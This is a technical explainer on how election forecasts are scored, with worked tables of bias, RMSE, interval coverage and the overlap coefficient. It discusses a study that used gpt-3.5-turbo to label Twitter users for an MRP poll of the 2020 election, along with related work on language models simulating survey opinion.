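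Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that accuracy alone will never let anyone choose between reasonable forecasts, partly because there are too few elections and partly because the models change from one election to the next. He mainly differs in thinking forecasts are still worth making, since journalists and gamblers will combine the polls somehow. Grimmer and colleagues reply that if accuracy can't distinguish between reasonable forecasts, nobody can know whether the published probabilities correspond to anything real.

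### Testing FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast

Barnett and Sarfati (2023), in *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024*, tried to test a single election's forecasts while allowing for correlation. FiveThirtyEight had published an 80% interval for Trump's vote share in every state. Barnett and Sarfati assumed each forecast followed a bell curve, derived the full distribution from the interval, and found the percentile at which the actual result fell. This percentile is the PIT value on a scale of 0 to 100. If all the distributions were right, the percentiles would average 50.

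They averaged 69.5. If the 51 states were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 4.07, so the result would be about 4.8 standard deviations too high and the forecast would clearly fail.

Barnett and Sarfati had no direct data on how the vote-share errors were correlated. They estimated the correlation by counting how often each of the 1,275 pairs of states had backed the same candidate between 1976 and 2016 and combining those counts with FiveThirtyEight's win probabilities. Accounting for correlation roughly doubled the standard deviation of the number of states Trump would carry, from 1.79 to 3.66. They assumed it would increase the standard deviation of the average percentile by the same factor, which put the observed average about 2.4 standard deviations above its expected value, with a p-value of 0.016. They still rejected the hypothesis that all 51 distributions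 were accurate.

This conclusion depends on doubling the standard deviation, which amounts to treating the 51 states as about 13 independent ones. In the national-plus-local example, they would count as fewer than two independent states, and an average percentile of 69.5 would be only 0.8 standard deviations too high. The result stops being significant at the 5% level once the average correlation between the states' percentiles exceeds about 0.1. A correlation estimated from who won each state is also likely to be too low, because a shared polling error moves the vote share in Wyoming and Massachusetts without changing who wins either.

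As further support for their finding, Barnett and Sarfati report that FiveThirtyEight underestimated Trump in 47 of the 51 states, and by an average of 1.9 points of vote share across all 51. But a single shared error of that size would put nearly every state on the same side, so the 47 states mostly repeat the evidence of one error. Gelman judged the 2020 error, about 2 points of vote share, to be within the forecasts' stated uncertainty.

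A more convincing result from the same test is that the forecasts were too low by 2.56 points in the states Trump won and by 1.26 in those he lost. The shortfall grew by about 0.55 points for every 10 points of forecast Trump share (p = 0.004). A national error of the same size in every state would not create this slope, but errors shared by similar states could still make the p-value too small.

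The results were consistent with FiveThirtyEight's win probabilities. Those probabilities implied about 5.2 wrong calls in 56 contests, counting congressional districts, and there were three. In the nine states FiveThirtyEight considered most likely to decide the election, they implied 1.8 Trump wins, and he won two. Barnett and Sarfati call this an excellent performance, and explain that it was possible despite the error in vote shares because the candidates were much more than 2 points apart in most states.

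### What one election can refute

One election is a good test of how states differ from one another. Subtracting the average error from all 51 errors removes the national part and leaves the local part. When the true local standard deviation is 2 points, the estimate from a single election will fall between 1.6 and 2.4 about 95% of the time, so the results would almost certainly show that a forecaster who claimed 1 point was wrong. Attenuation is also visible in one election because it appears as a slope across states instead of a uniform shift.

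A single election can also refute the claim that state errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side. If the claim were true, the chance of at least 47 of 51 errors falling on the same side would be about one in four billion.

The likely size of the national error is harder to estimate, because each election provides only one example of it. If the error in one election is 5 points, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.2 to 160 points. Using the four errors from 2012 to 2024 only narrows the interval to between 1.8 and 8.8 points, assuming the errors are independent and centred on zero. Forecasters can therefore defend a standard deviation of either 3 or 5 points, though the two values produce noticeably different win probabilities.

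Tail probabilities are harder still to check. A calibrated 95% interval for the national vote should miss about once in 80 years. In an easier case from Gelman and colleagues, ten independent events each have a stated probability of 70%, and anything from five to nine successes would be consistent with calibration. A single result can be strong evidence only against an extreme forecast. Trump's victory in 2016 was strong evidence against models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance, but not against FiveThirtyEight's, which gave Trump about 30%.

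Cerina's 61% coverage falls between these cases. The poll's bias on the margin was -2.6 points and its RMSE was 7.3, so the average error accounts for only 13% of the squared error. A bad national year could explain low coverage for the calibrated forecaster in the example, but it cannot explain it here. Cerina attributes the large RMSE to attenuation, which is also a shared error. One fault in the model moves many safe districts at once, so the misses are far from independent. But the direction of this error is known in advance, so a calibrated forecaster can't treat it as chance. The 2024 result is good evidence that the intervals were too narrow or badly centred in the safe districts.

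It is much weaker evidence against the poll's national uncertainty. Cerina's poll implied that the national margin would move 2.5 points towards Trump from 2020, and it moved 5.9. About 8.7% of the draws were at least as favourable to Trump as the result, so the result was just inside the 90% interval. But this is one independent trial, and a forecaster whose 90% intervals were half as wide as they should be would still capture the result 59% of the time.

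## Where do the scores disagree about the same forecast?

The table below shows the scores of the three invented forecasts. The last row gives the number of states where each forecast has the actual winner ahead.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | -3.00 | -0.35 | 0.00 |
| RMSE | 3.00 | 4.14 | 2.45 |
| Rank correlation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| 90% interval coverage | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
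| Winners called | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Forecast C has the lowest RMSE, no bias and full coverage, but it gets the most winners wrong. Forecast B gets every winner right despite having the highest RMSE and the lowest coverage. This happens because B's large errors are in safe states, while C's are in the two closest states.

Counting winners is a weak test here because all three forecasters were nearly certain about four of the six states, so the count depends on states 3 and 4. B gave its favourites there only a 59% and a 68% chance of winning. Adding up the favourites' chances over all six states gives an expected 5.2 correct calls for B, 5.5 for A and 5.6 for C. C got the fewest right despite having the highest expected count, but a little luck in two states could have reversed the order.

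B's perfect record of calling winners also depends on shrinking the margins towards zero, which can never change who is ahead. MRP pulls estimates towards an average that may not be a tie. If B had moved each margin 30% of the way towards a Republican lead of 3 points, its forecast for state 3 would have been +0.2, and it would have called the wrong winner.

### A poll made from tweets

Scores for real forecasts conflict in similar ways. Cerina and Duch's *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (Royal Society Open Science, March 2026) compares nine sets of estimates for the 2020 presidential vote in the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

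Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million English-language tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden, posted by 492,539 Twitter users between July and election day. They then gave OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo a user's profile and recent tweets, and used it to select the user's likely age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, 2016 vote and 2020 vote from fixed lists. This produced data in the form of a survey, without anyone answering questions, for less than a cent per user.

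The model labelled two samples this way, one of 4,459 users with 10 tweets each and one of 30,154 users with 5 tweets each. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled a third sample of 4,293 users. The model had also labelled 94% of these users from 10 tweets, so the first and third samples differ mainly in who did the labelling. Finally, 2,492 of the workers reported their own characteristics and votes in an ordinary online survey.

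All four samples are unrepresentative. For comparison, Cerina and Duch used the American National Election Study (ANES), an academic survey that invites a random sample of households. It had 8,280 respondents and a 37% response rate, and it cost more than $70 per respondent. Another version adds telephone polls that ABC News and The Washington Post ran in seven states.

Each of these six datasets went through the same MRP model, with one addition for samples that contain too many supporters of one side. X users leaned heavily Democratic: among those to whom the workers assigned a vote for Trump or Biden, only 31% were Trump voters. The addition is a correction by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, which enters the regression as a fixed term:

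Offset = log[ (n₁/N₁) / (n₀/N₀) ]

Here n₁ and N₁ are the numbers of a candidate's supporters in the sample and in the electorate, and n₀ and N₀ are the corresponding numbers for everyone else. The analyst includes the offset when fitting the model and leaves it out when predicting. If Trump has 31% of the sample but 46% of the electorate, leaving it out multiplies his odds in every group by 1.9, so a group that is evenly split in the sample becomes roughly 65% for Trump.

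N₁ is unknown before an election, so Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight's national predictions, averaged over the campaign. Their AI poll is therefore not independent of traditional polls. But the correction doesn't force the final estimates to match FiveThirtyEight's. Estimates from the six datasets used the same national figures, yet their biases on the margin ranged from 0 to -9 points.

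### The scores for 2020

The table gives the scores on the margin, with bias and RMSE in percentage points. The paper reports them as fractions, so an RMSE of 0.10 there is 10 points here.

| Forecast | Bias | RMSE | Pearson correlation | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, model labels, 10 tweets | -5 | 6 | 0.99 | 65% |
| X, model labels, 5 tweets | -9 | 10 | 0.99 | 14% |
| X, human labels | -9 | 11 | 0.98 | 47% |
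| Mechanical Turk survey | 0 | 9 | 0.93 | 84% |
| ANES | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 100% |
| ANES plus state polls | -2 | 3 | 0.99 | 98% |
| ANES without a model | -8 | 17 | 0.83 | |
| Uniform swing | 1 | 3 | 0.99 | |
| FiveThirtyEight | -4 | 5 | 0.99 | 88% |

The paper's formula for bias is result minus forecast, but its reported values are forecast minus result. For example, it describes a value of -0.09 for the Republican share as an anti-Republican bias. Negative values therefore mean the forecast was too Democratic, as before. The paper also lists coverage of 0.83 for the unmodelled ANES data and 0.99 for uniform swing. These are probably misprints, because they repeat the correlations in the rows above and the paper reports no coverage for either benchmark on the separate party shares.

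The 5-tweet sample and the Mechanical Turk survey have nearly the same RMSE but differ sharply in bias, correlation and interval coverage. Even allowing for rounding, bias accounts for at least two-thirds of the squared error in the 5-tweet sample and practically none of it in the survey. The 5-tweet sample ordered the states almost perfectly, but its intervals contained only seven of the 51 results. The survey's intervals contained 43, although it had the lowest correlation of the six modelled datasets. Adding 9 points to every state would have reduced the 5-tweet sample's RMSE to about 4, or 6 at most, while no uniform shift would have helped the survey.

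An RMSE of 9 with no bias could come from attenuation or from random errors in individual states. The correlation helps tell them apart, because attenuation alone hardly lowers it. If state margins have a standard deviation of about 20 points, random errors of about 8 points would produce a correlation of 0.93 and account for most of the RMSE. Errors of that size are plausible for a survey with about 49 respondents per state.

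The survey also shows that a forecast with large errors can have good coverage if its intervals are wide enough. If errors are normally distributed, an RMSE of 9 and coverage of 84% imply 90% intervals of about 13 points either side. Intervals that wide would give a candidate who is 8 points ahead a 15% chance of losing. FiveThirtyEight achieved slightly better coverage with errors little more than half as large.

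Cerina and Duch conclude that their AI estimates are on par with FiveThirtyEight's. That is nearly true of the point estimates from the 10-tweet sample, which were worse by 1 point on both bias and RMSE and had the same correlation. The AI intervals were clearly worse, covering the result in 33 states to FiveThirtyEight's 45, and Cerina and Duch acknowledge that the AI poll falls short mainly on coverage. This matters to anyone who needs the probability of winning a state, because that probability depends on the uncertainty the intervals describe.

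FiveThirtyEight had a higher RMSE than the uniform swing baseline, which uses no state polls but was given the true national swing. If the baseline's national figure had been as far off as FiveThirtyEight's, its RMSE would also have been about 5. The comparison is therefore a poor argument against state polling, because it mostly reflects the national part of FiveThirtyEight's error.

Interval coverage can differ for the same forecast depending on whether it is measured on vote shares or margins. FiveThirtyEight's intervals covered all 51 results for each party's vote share but only 88% of the margins. Errors and intervals should both be roughly twice as large for the margin as for a single party's share, so the coverage figures should match. The margin intervals may have been calculated as if the two shares were independent, which would make them about 30% too narrow.

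### Swings and trends

Six of the nine correlations are 0.99, so correlation barely distinguishes the forecasts. R², the share of the non-uniform swing between 2016 and 2020 that each forecast explained, distinguishes them much better.

| Forecast | Democratic swing | Republican swing |
|---|---|---|
| X, model labels, 10 tweets | 22% | 45% |
| X, model labels, 5 tweets | 18% | 22% |
| X, human labels | 13% | 8% |
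| Mechanical Turk survey | 1% | 30% |
| ANES | 61% | 56% |
| ANES plus state polls | 72% | 61% |
| Uniform swing | 0% | 0% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 62% | 61% |

The paper's text gives 42.3% instead of 45% for the 10-tweet sample's Republican swing, but the difference is too small to change the ranking. According to the study's 2023 version, these figures are squared correlations, the more lenient version of R².

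The 10-tweet sample and FiveThirtyEight were close on bias, RMSE and correlation, but FiveThirtyEight explained nearly three times as much of the Democratic swing. The Mechanical Turk survey's estimates for the Democrats were right on average but barely predicted where the party would gain more than elsewhere. ANES did well in both columns, which suggests that the MRP model can recover swings when the sample is good.

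Cerina and Duch also compared daily national estimates with FiveThirtyEight's polling average over the last 30 days of the campaign. Estimates from the 10-tweet sample correlated with the average at 0.83 for the Democratic share but 0.2 for the Republican share. Estimates from the Mechanical Turk survey correlated at 0.71 for the Republican share and had no meaningful relationship with the average for the Democratic share. The ANES estimates were among the most accurate on the state results but were largely uncorrelated with the polling average.

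These trend correlations are weak evidence either way. The national Republican share in the polling average stayed between 41.8% and 43.4% over those 30 days, so a little noise can change the correlation a lot. The polling average is also an estimate, unlike the state results.

### Good scores from doubtful labels

OpenAI's model had training data up to September 2021, which could have included the 2020 result. Cerina and Duch accept that this information probably affected the labels, but consider it far-fetched, though not impossible, that a model labelling users one at a time would adjust its answers to reproduce the overall vote. The 5-tweet sample gives them some support, since the same model with the same training data produced a forecast 9 points too Democratic. The swing figures are harder to defend because the prompt included the user's stated location, and the model could have used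 information about which states had moved towards Trump when labelling ambiguous users.

Comparing the model's labels with the workers' gives more evidence about where the accuracy came from. Both labelled the 2020 vote of 3,537 users. When both assigned a user to Trump or Biden, their labels matched 97% of the time. They agreed much less about who would stay home. The workers put 354 users in this group and the model put 366, but only 71 users were in both groups. Trump's share of the major-party voters was 31% by the workers' labels and 32% by the model's.

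A one-point difference in current vote can't easily explain why the RMSE was 6 with the model's labels and 11 with the workers' labels. The 2023 version tentatively attributes the gap to the labels for 2016 vote. Past vote is a strong predictor in the MRP model, and the combinations of 2016 and 2020 votes in the model's labels fit the actual swing better than those in the workers' labels.

Some of the model's other labels are hard to believe. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a second human rater with the model would move a net 590 users in a sample of 1,000 into the top income bracket, above $100,000. They don't have the users' true incomes to check this against. A forecast built on the model's labels still predicted the vote better than one built on the workers' labels, so a low RMSE on state results is poor evidence that the individual labels are correct.

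### Why larger samples can have worse coverage

Cerina and Duch also tested their method on 150 simulated populations, each with a million people living in 51 areas and choosing between three options. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 people, either at random or through a selection process that left out a different share of each option's supporters, much as a social-media site attracts more of one party's voters. The table compares the selected samples with random samples analysed by the uncorrected version of the same model.

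| Selected samples | Absolute bias | RMSE | Correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | +9.3 points | +8.4 points | -0.088 | -44.5 points |
| With the correction | +1.5 points | +2.8 points | -0.079 | -15.0 points |

The correction removed most of the extra bias and recovered about two-thirds of the lost coverage, but it hardly improved the correlation, because a roughly uniform shift barely affects correlation.

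In the selected samples, RMSE and correlation kept improving as the samples grew, while coverage got worse. Larger samples narrowed the intervals but left the selection bias in place, as happens with polls that share a 2-point bias.

Suppose Forecast A's intervals reflected only sampling error, and its pollster quadrupled the sample but kept reaching too many Democrats, with the estimates staying the same. The intervals would shrink to 2.5 points on either side of each estimate and cover none of the six results, but the bias, RMSE and rank correlation would not change.

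For a simple poll, we can measure the bias b in standard errors. With n respondents and a true vote share p:

z = b × √n / √( p(1 − p) )

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same dependence on √n for close races in states that a pollster samples at the same rate. In data from the 2024 presidential election, it finds larger errors in Trump's vote share in the states with larger samples.

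Statisticians call this the Big Data Paradox. It appeared clearly in three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The smallest survey, by Axios and Ipsos, was less than a tenth the size of the others, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census Bureau survey's intervals missed it in almost every wave, and those of the survey run through Facebook were so narrow that they had practically no chance of containing it.

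Cerina and Duch see the same pattern in their 2020 results, where the largest unrepresentative sample had the worst coverage and the smallest had the best. Four samples are weak evidence, and they differed in more than size. The 10-tweet and human-labelled samples were almost the same size, but their coverage was 65% and 47% respectively. The 5-tweet sample was nearly seven times as large as the 10-tweet sample, but also had nearly twice the bias.

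A rough bell-curve calculation can separate the effect of larger errors from that of narrower intervals. Based on the rounded scores, the 10-tweet sample's intervals extended about 6 points either side of the estimate on average. Intervals that wide around the 5-tweet sample's estimates would have covered only about a quarter of the states. Larger errors therefore explain most of the drop in coverage from 65% to 14%, and narrower intervals explain the rest. Cerina and Duch attribute the larger errors to poor labels, since the model had less text to work with. The simulation is better evidence for the effect of sample size because it holds data quality constant.

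They still recommend larger samples, but warn that beyond 10,000 respondents the gains in RMSE and correlation are minimal and unrepresentative samples lose coverage. Another remedy would be to account for uncertainty in the labels. Their MRP model treats every label as certain, but a language model's guess about someone's past vote from five tweets is far from it. The 2023 version suggests asking the language model for several labels per user and including the variation among them in the final estimates. This should widen the intervals, but it wouldn't correct the estimates if the labels are all biased in the same direction.

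### Which score detects which fault

A forecaster can work backwards from a set of scores to the likely fault, provided they know how each fault affects each score. The table at the end of this section shows this for 51 states whose margins follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The sound forecast has independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points and correctly sized 90% intervals, which extend 4.9 points either side. Each later row adds one fault to it:

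- The uniform bias makes every state 4 points too Democratic.
- The attenuation shrinks every forecast margin by a fifth towards zero.
- The noise doubles the typical error in the seven closest states.
- The last two rows halve and double the width of the intervals without changing the estimates.

A score detects a fault if it differs clearly from the value in the top row. Bias detects only the uniform shift. RMSE detects the shift and the attenuation but responds weakly to noise in the close states, and correlation barely changes with any of the faults. The uniform shift and noise in close states each increase the number of wrong winners, but by only one or two states, which chance could easily hide in a single election. Only coverage detects intervals of the wrong width.

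Different faults can produce similar values on the same score. The shift and the narrow intervals both bring coverage to about 60%, and the shift and the attenuation both raise the RMSE to about 5. In both cases, the bias distinguishes the shift from the other fault. No single column identifies attenuation, so a high RMSE with little bias is a reason to check the slope.

| Forecast | Bias | RMSE | Rank correlation | 90% coverage | Wrong winners |
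|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Uniform bias | -4 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 62% | 4.3 |
| Attenuation | 0 | 4.7 | 0.99 | 71% | 2.4 |
| Noise in close states | 0 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 86% | 3.1 |
| Intervals too narrow | 0 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 59% | 2.4 |
| Intervals too wide | 0 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 2.4 |

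## What does the overlap coefficient measure, and how is it computed?

Unlike the other four scores, the overlap coefficient (OVL) compares two predictive distributions with each other, not a forecast with a result. If p and q are two probability densities for a district's margin y:

OVL = ∫ min(p(y), q(y)) dy

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both density curves when they are drawn on the same graph. It is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they have no possible result in common.

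A high OVL shows that two forecasts agree, but both can still be inaccurate. In state 5 of the invented election, Forecasts A and B both predict a margin of +7 with the same interval. Their OVL is 1, but the result was +10. OVL also can't score a forecast against the certified result, because the result is a single value and shares no area with any forecast.

### One minus the total variation distance

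For any two numbers a and b, the smaller one equals half of their sum minus half of the gap between them:

min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|

Applying this at every value of y and integrating gives the following, because each density has a total area of 1:

OVL = 1 − ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy

The last term is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities of any single event under the two distributions. This largest difference occurs for the event that y falls where p is higher than q. The two probabilities of that event differ by the area between the curves in that region, which is half of the total area between them.

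If two forecasts for a state have an OVL of 0.87, their probabilities of a Republican win can differ by at most 13 points. Forecasts A and C have this overlap in state 4, where they give the Republican a 37% and a 26% chance, a difference of 11 points.

OVL also measures how hard the two distributions are to tell apart. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, show that if someone always attributes a value to the distribution with the higher density there, OVL is the sum of the error rates for the two distributions. When a value is equally likely to come from either distribution, the probability of a wrong guess is OVL/2, which is 50% if the distributions are identical.

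### Origins, and a different coefficient with the same name

Pastore and Calcagnì trace the overlap coefficient to Gini and Livada in 1943 and Weitzman in 1970. In a report for the Census Bureau, Weitzman used it to compare the incomes of white and Black families in the United States. In 1989, Inman and Bradley presented it as a general measure of agreement between distributions and studied how to estimate it for two normal distributions. Ecologists use overlap coefficients to describe how much two species depend on the same resources (Mulekar and Mishra, 1994, *Overlap Coefficients of Two Normal Densities*).

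Another "overlap coefficient", also known as the Szymkiewicz–Simpson coefficient, compares sets. *Backbone extraction through statistical edge filtering* defines it as the number of items two sets share, divided by the size of the smaller set. If one pollster covers only the seven swing states and another covers every state, their lists of states have a set overlap of 7/7, or 1, whether or not their estimates agree.

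### Two bell curves

If two bell curves have the same spread, they cross once, halfway between their centres. Each contributes the tail on the far side of that point, so:

OVL = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the gap between the centres in standard deviations. A gap of 1 gives an OVL of 0.62, and a gap of 2 gives 0.32.

Two normal curves with the same centre but different spreads cross twice. If one standard deviation is double the other, the curves cross at 1.36 times the smaller standard deviation on either side of the centre. The wider curve is lower between the crossings, where it has 50.3% of its area. The narrower curve is lower outside them, where it has 17.4% of its area. Adding these two areas gives an OVL of 0.68, about the same as for two equally wide curves whose centres are 0.83 standard deviations apart.

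A single OVL can't show whether two forecasts differ in their centres or in their confidence. The table compares Forecast A's prediction for state 4 with two other possible forecasts, each shown with its 90% interval.

| Forecast | OVL with Forecast A | Chance of a Republican win |
|---|---|---|
| -1, ±5 (Forecast A) | 1 | 37% |
| -3.5, ±5 | 0.68 | 12% |
| -1, ±10 | 0.68 | 43% |

The second and third forecasts have the same overlap with Forecast A, even though the second gives a Republican win a much lower probability than A does and the third gives it a slightly higher one.

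Pastore and Calcagnì's own example shows how easily this causes confusion. They compare two experimental groups whose average scores are 0.59 standard deviations apart and find an overlap of 0.64, which they take as a sign that the groups differ less than their averages suggest. But with equal spreads, a gap of 0.59 would give an overlap of 0.77. The groups therefore differ more than their averages suggest, because one group's scores have about six times the variance of the other's.

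Changing the scale doesn't affect OVL, as long as the change preserves the order of the values. In a two-candidate race, two forecasts therefore have the same OVL on vote share as on the margin, whereas RMSE is twice as large on the margin.

### Estimating OVL from draws

Simulated draws don't give the densities directly, so the analyst has to estimate them. The simplest way is to sort both sets of draws into the same histogram bins, take the smaller of the two shares in each bin, and add these up. The result depends on the bin width. A single bin containing all the draws would always give an OVL of 1, while extremely narrow bins would give almost 0 because hardly any draws from the two sets would share a bin.

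Most researchers use kernel density estimation instead. It places a small bell curve on every draw and averages these curves to get a smooth density. The width of the small curves is the bandwidth, h. Eidous and Almasri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise*, set it with a common rule of thumb:

h = 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5)

In this formula, n is the number of draws, and s is the smaller of their standard deviation and their interquartile range divided by 1.34. For 500 draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, h is about 0.9 points. Pastore's package then evaluates both densities at 1,024 equally spaced points, takes the lower one at each, and calculates the area under those lower values with the trapezoidal rule.

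A bandwidth that is too wide spreads out both densities and raises the estimated overlap. Two forecasts 6 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, have a true OVL of 0.32. A bandwidth of 0.9 points raises the estimate to 0.34, and one of 3 points raises it to 0.48. A bandwidth that is too narrow lowers the estimate, because it leaves random bumps in both curves that rarely coincide.

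Some of this noise remains even at a sensible bandwidth, and it matters most when the forecasts are nearly the same. For two identical bell-shaped forecasts, the rule of thumb gives an average OVL of about 0.89 with 50 independent draws each, 0.95 with 500 and 0.98 with 5,000. Cerina's polls have about 500 draws each, so their estimated OVL is unlikely to go much above 0.95.

Eidous and Almasri found the same downward bias in simulations with three distributions. In one case the true overlap was 0.86, but the estimates averaged about 0.76 with 50 observations from each distribution. The typical error was about 0.12 in that case and 0.03 when the true overlap was 0.07. They divide the error by the true overlap, which turns the 0.03 into 42%, and so they report that the method becomes less reliable when there is little overlap.

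An analyst who assumes that each set of draws is normally distributed needs only their means and standard deviations to compute the overlap. Eidous and Alsheyyab (2026), in *A Simpson–Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient*, put these into the normal density formula and integrate numerically. The assumption can change the result a lot. For the exam scores of 22 male and 59 female students, Pastore and Calcagnì got an overlap of 0.91 from the equal-spread formula and 0.66 from kernel estimates. They attribute the gap to the irregular shape of the scores, though noise probably accounts for some of it too, given so few students.

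Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto (2022), in *A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient*, estimate the overlap without estimating densities. They cut the number line at one or more points, find the share of each sample in each piece, and add up the smaller share from each piece. They choose the cuts that make this total lowest. With a single cut, the total equals 1 minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. One cut is enough when the density curves cross once. The pair with the same centre and doubled spread needs two cuts to reach the correct 0.68; one cut would give 0.84. Johno and Nakamoto (2023), in *Decision Tree-Based Estimation of the Overlap of Two Probability Distributions*, proved that an earlier estimator of theirs converges to the true overlap.

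### Why significance tests don't suit simulated draws

Several of these researchers want to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) does this by randomly reassigning the observations to the two groups thousands of times and counting how often the overlap is as low as in the real data. In one example, 29 people read common and rare English words. Their reaction times to the two kinds of word had an overlap of 0.64, and 23 of 3,000 reassignments gave an overlap that low (p = 0.008). A t-test, which compares only the averages, found no significant difference (p = 0.16).

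This works for reaction times because each one is a new piece of evidence. A forecaster's draws come from a model that can generate any number of them, and with enough draws even a trivial difference between two forecasts becomes statistically significant. The same objection applies to confidence intervals for OVL, which on simulated draws show only how precisely the computer has calculated the overlap. Statisticians are still developing these intervals, as in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (2026).

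### People's answers and uncertainty about an average

The overlap between two polls can vary widely depending on which distributions the analyst compares. Suppose the Republican has 50% of the two-party vote in one poll and 52% in the other. The distributions of individual answers are then 50–50 and 52–48. Adding the smaller of the two polls' shares for each candidate gives an OVL of 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98.

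The analyst could instead compare the polls' uncertainty about the Republican's share. Each distribution is then a bell curve centered on that poll's estimate that narrows as the sample grows.

| Respondents in each poll | OVL of answers | OVL of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The polls are 2 points apart in every row. The last column falls because larger samples make chance a less plausible explanation for the gap. A low OVL of this kind can therefore mean that two polls disagree badly or that both have very large samples.

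Pastore and Calcagnì use both kinds of distribution. The exam scores describe individual students. In another example, they estimate an effect for men and for women, and run 1,000 simulations of the uncertainty in each estimate. The two sets of simulations overlap by 21%, which they interpret as a moderate difference between the sexes. But with the same estimates and many more participants, the overlap would fall towards zero.

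Cerina measures how much the uncertainty in the AI-run poll overlaps with the uncertainty in traditional ones. Traditional pollsters don't publish draws, so Cerina simulates them from the number of respondents who support each candidate. The simulation uses the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. Like published margins of error, the simulated draws include only sampling error and are too narrow, which affects the overlap.

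### Other ways to compare distributions

The Bhattacharyya coefficient multiplies the two densities and takes the square root, where OVL takes the smaller one:

BC = ∫ √(p(y) q(y)) dy

It also runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the densities, with p supplying the weights:

KL = ∫ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) dy

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q usually changes its value, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to outcomes that have positive probability under p.

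The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. On a single scale such as the margin, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions, F and G:

W = ∫ |F(y) − G(y)| dy

It is easy to calculate from draws. If each forecast has 500 draws, the analyst sorts each set, pairs the draws in order from lowest to highest, and averages the 500 gaps. The analyst doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

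The table compares the four measures for pairs of bell-shaped forecasts of a margin. Both forecasts in a pair have a standard deviation of 3 points, except in the last row, where one has 6.

| Difference between the forecasts | OVL | Bhattacharyya | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points apart | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 3 points |
| 6 points apart | 0.32 | 0.61 | 2 | 6 points |
| 12 points apart | 0.05 | 0.14 | 8 | 12 points |
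| 24 points apart | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32 | 24 points |
| Same centre, one twice as wide | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.32 or 0.81 | 2.4 points |

Once two forecasts barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes OVL. A pollster 12 points from everyone else gets nearly the same OVL as one 24 points away, but half the Wasserstein distance. KL also keeps rising in the table, but it is hard to estimate from draws when the forecasts are far apart. It then depends on one forecast's density in places where that forecast has no draws.

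Wasserstein distance has the opposite weakness. For two equally wide curves, it equals the gap between their centres, so a 3-point gap counts the same whether both forecasts are vague or both are precise. OVL is more useful for judging whether a disagreement is large compared with the forecasts' uncertainty.

### Distances in studies of machine-estimated opinion

Many researchers now test whether language models can predict how people will answer a survey. They compare distributions of answers, and most use Wasserstein distance. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) and *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang) both follow OpinionQA, a 2023 benchmark based on American opinion surveys.

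They prefer the Wasserstein distance because survey answers often have an order. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moving people from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller error than moving them to "strongly disagree". Suppose people divide equally among five ordered answers, and a model moves 10% of them from the first answer to the second. The OVL is 0.90 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 steps. If the model moves them to the fifth answer instead, OVL, KL and the Bhattacharyya coefficient stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.4 steps.

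Other measures suit answers with no natural order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL that is always finite. It can include people who refused to answer, even though refusals have no place on a scale from agree to disagree. The study also reports an equal mix of the two distances. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, uses Wasserstein, Jensen-Shannon and the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of 1 minus the Bhattacharyya coefficient. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses both KL and Wasserstein for ratings on a five-point scale.

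When a question has only two answers, the choice of distance measure hardly matters, because total variation and Wasserstein distance both equal the gap in percentage points. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) report such gaps in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, which compares nine model configurations with five polls from 2024. All nine overestimated how many Americans had a favourable view of Kamala Harris.

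Scores based on Wasserstein distance can look high even for poor predictions. Mao and colleagues tested models on 3,918 polls from the social-media sites Reddit and Weibo, keeping only questions whose answers have a natural order. On their main score, which is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.89. A forecast that gave every answer the same share scored 0.70, and resampling the real votes scored 0.97. o3 picked the most popular answer in only 58% of polls.

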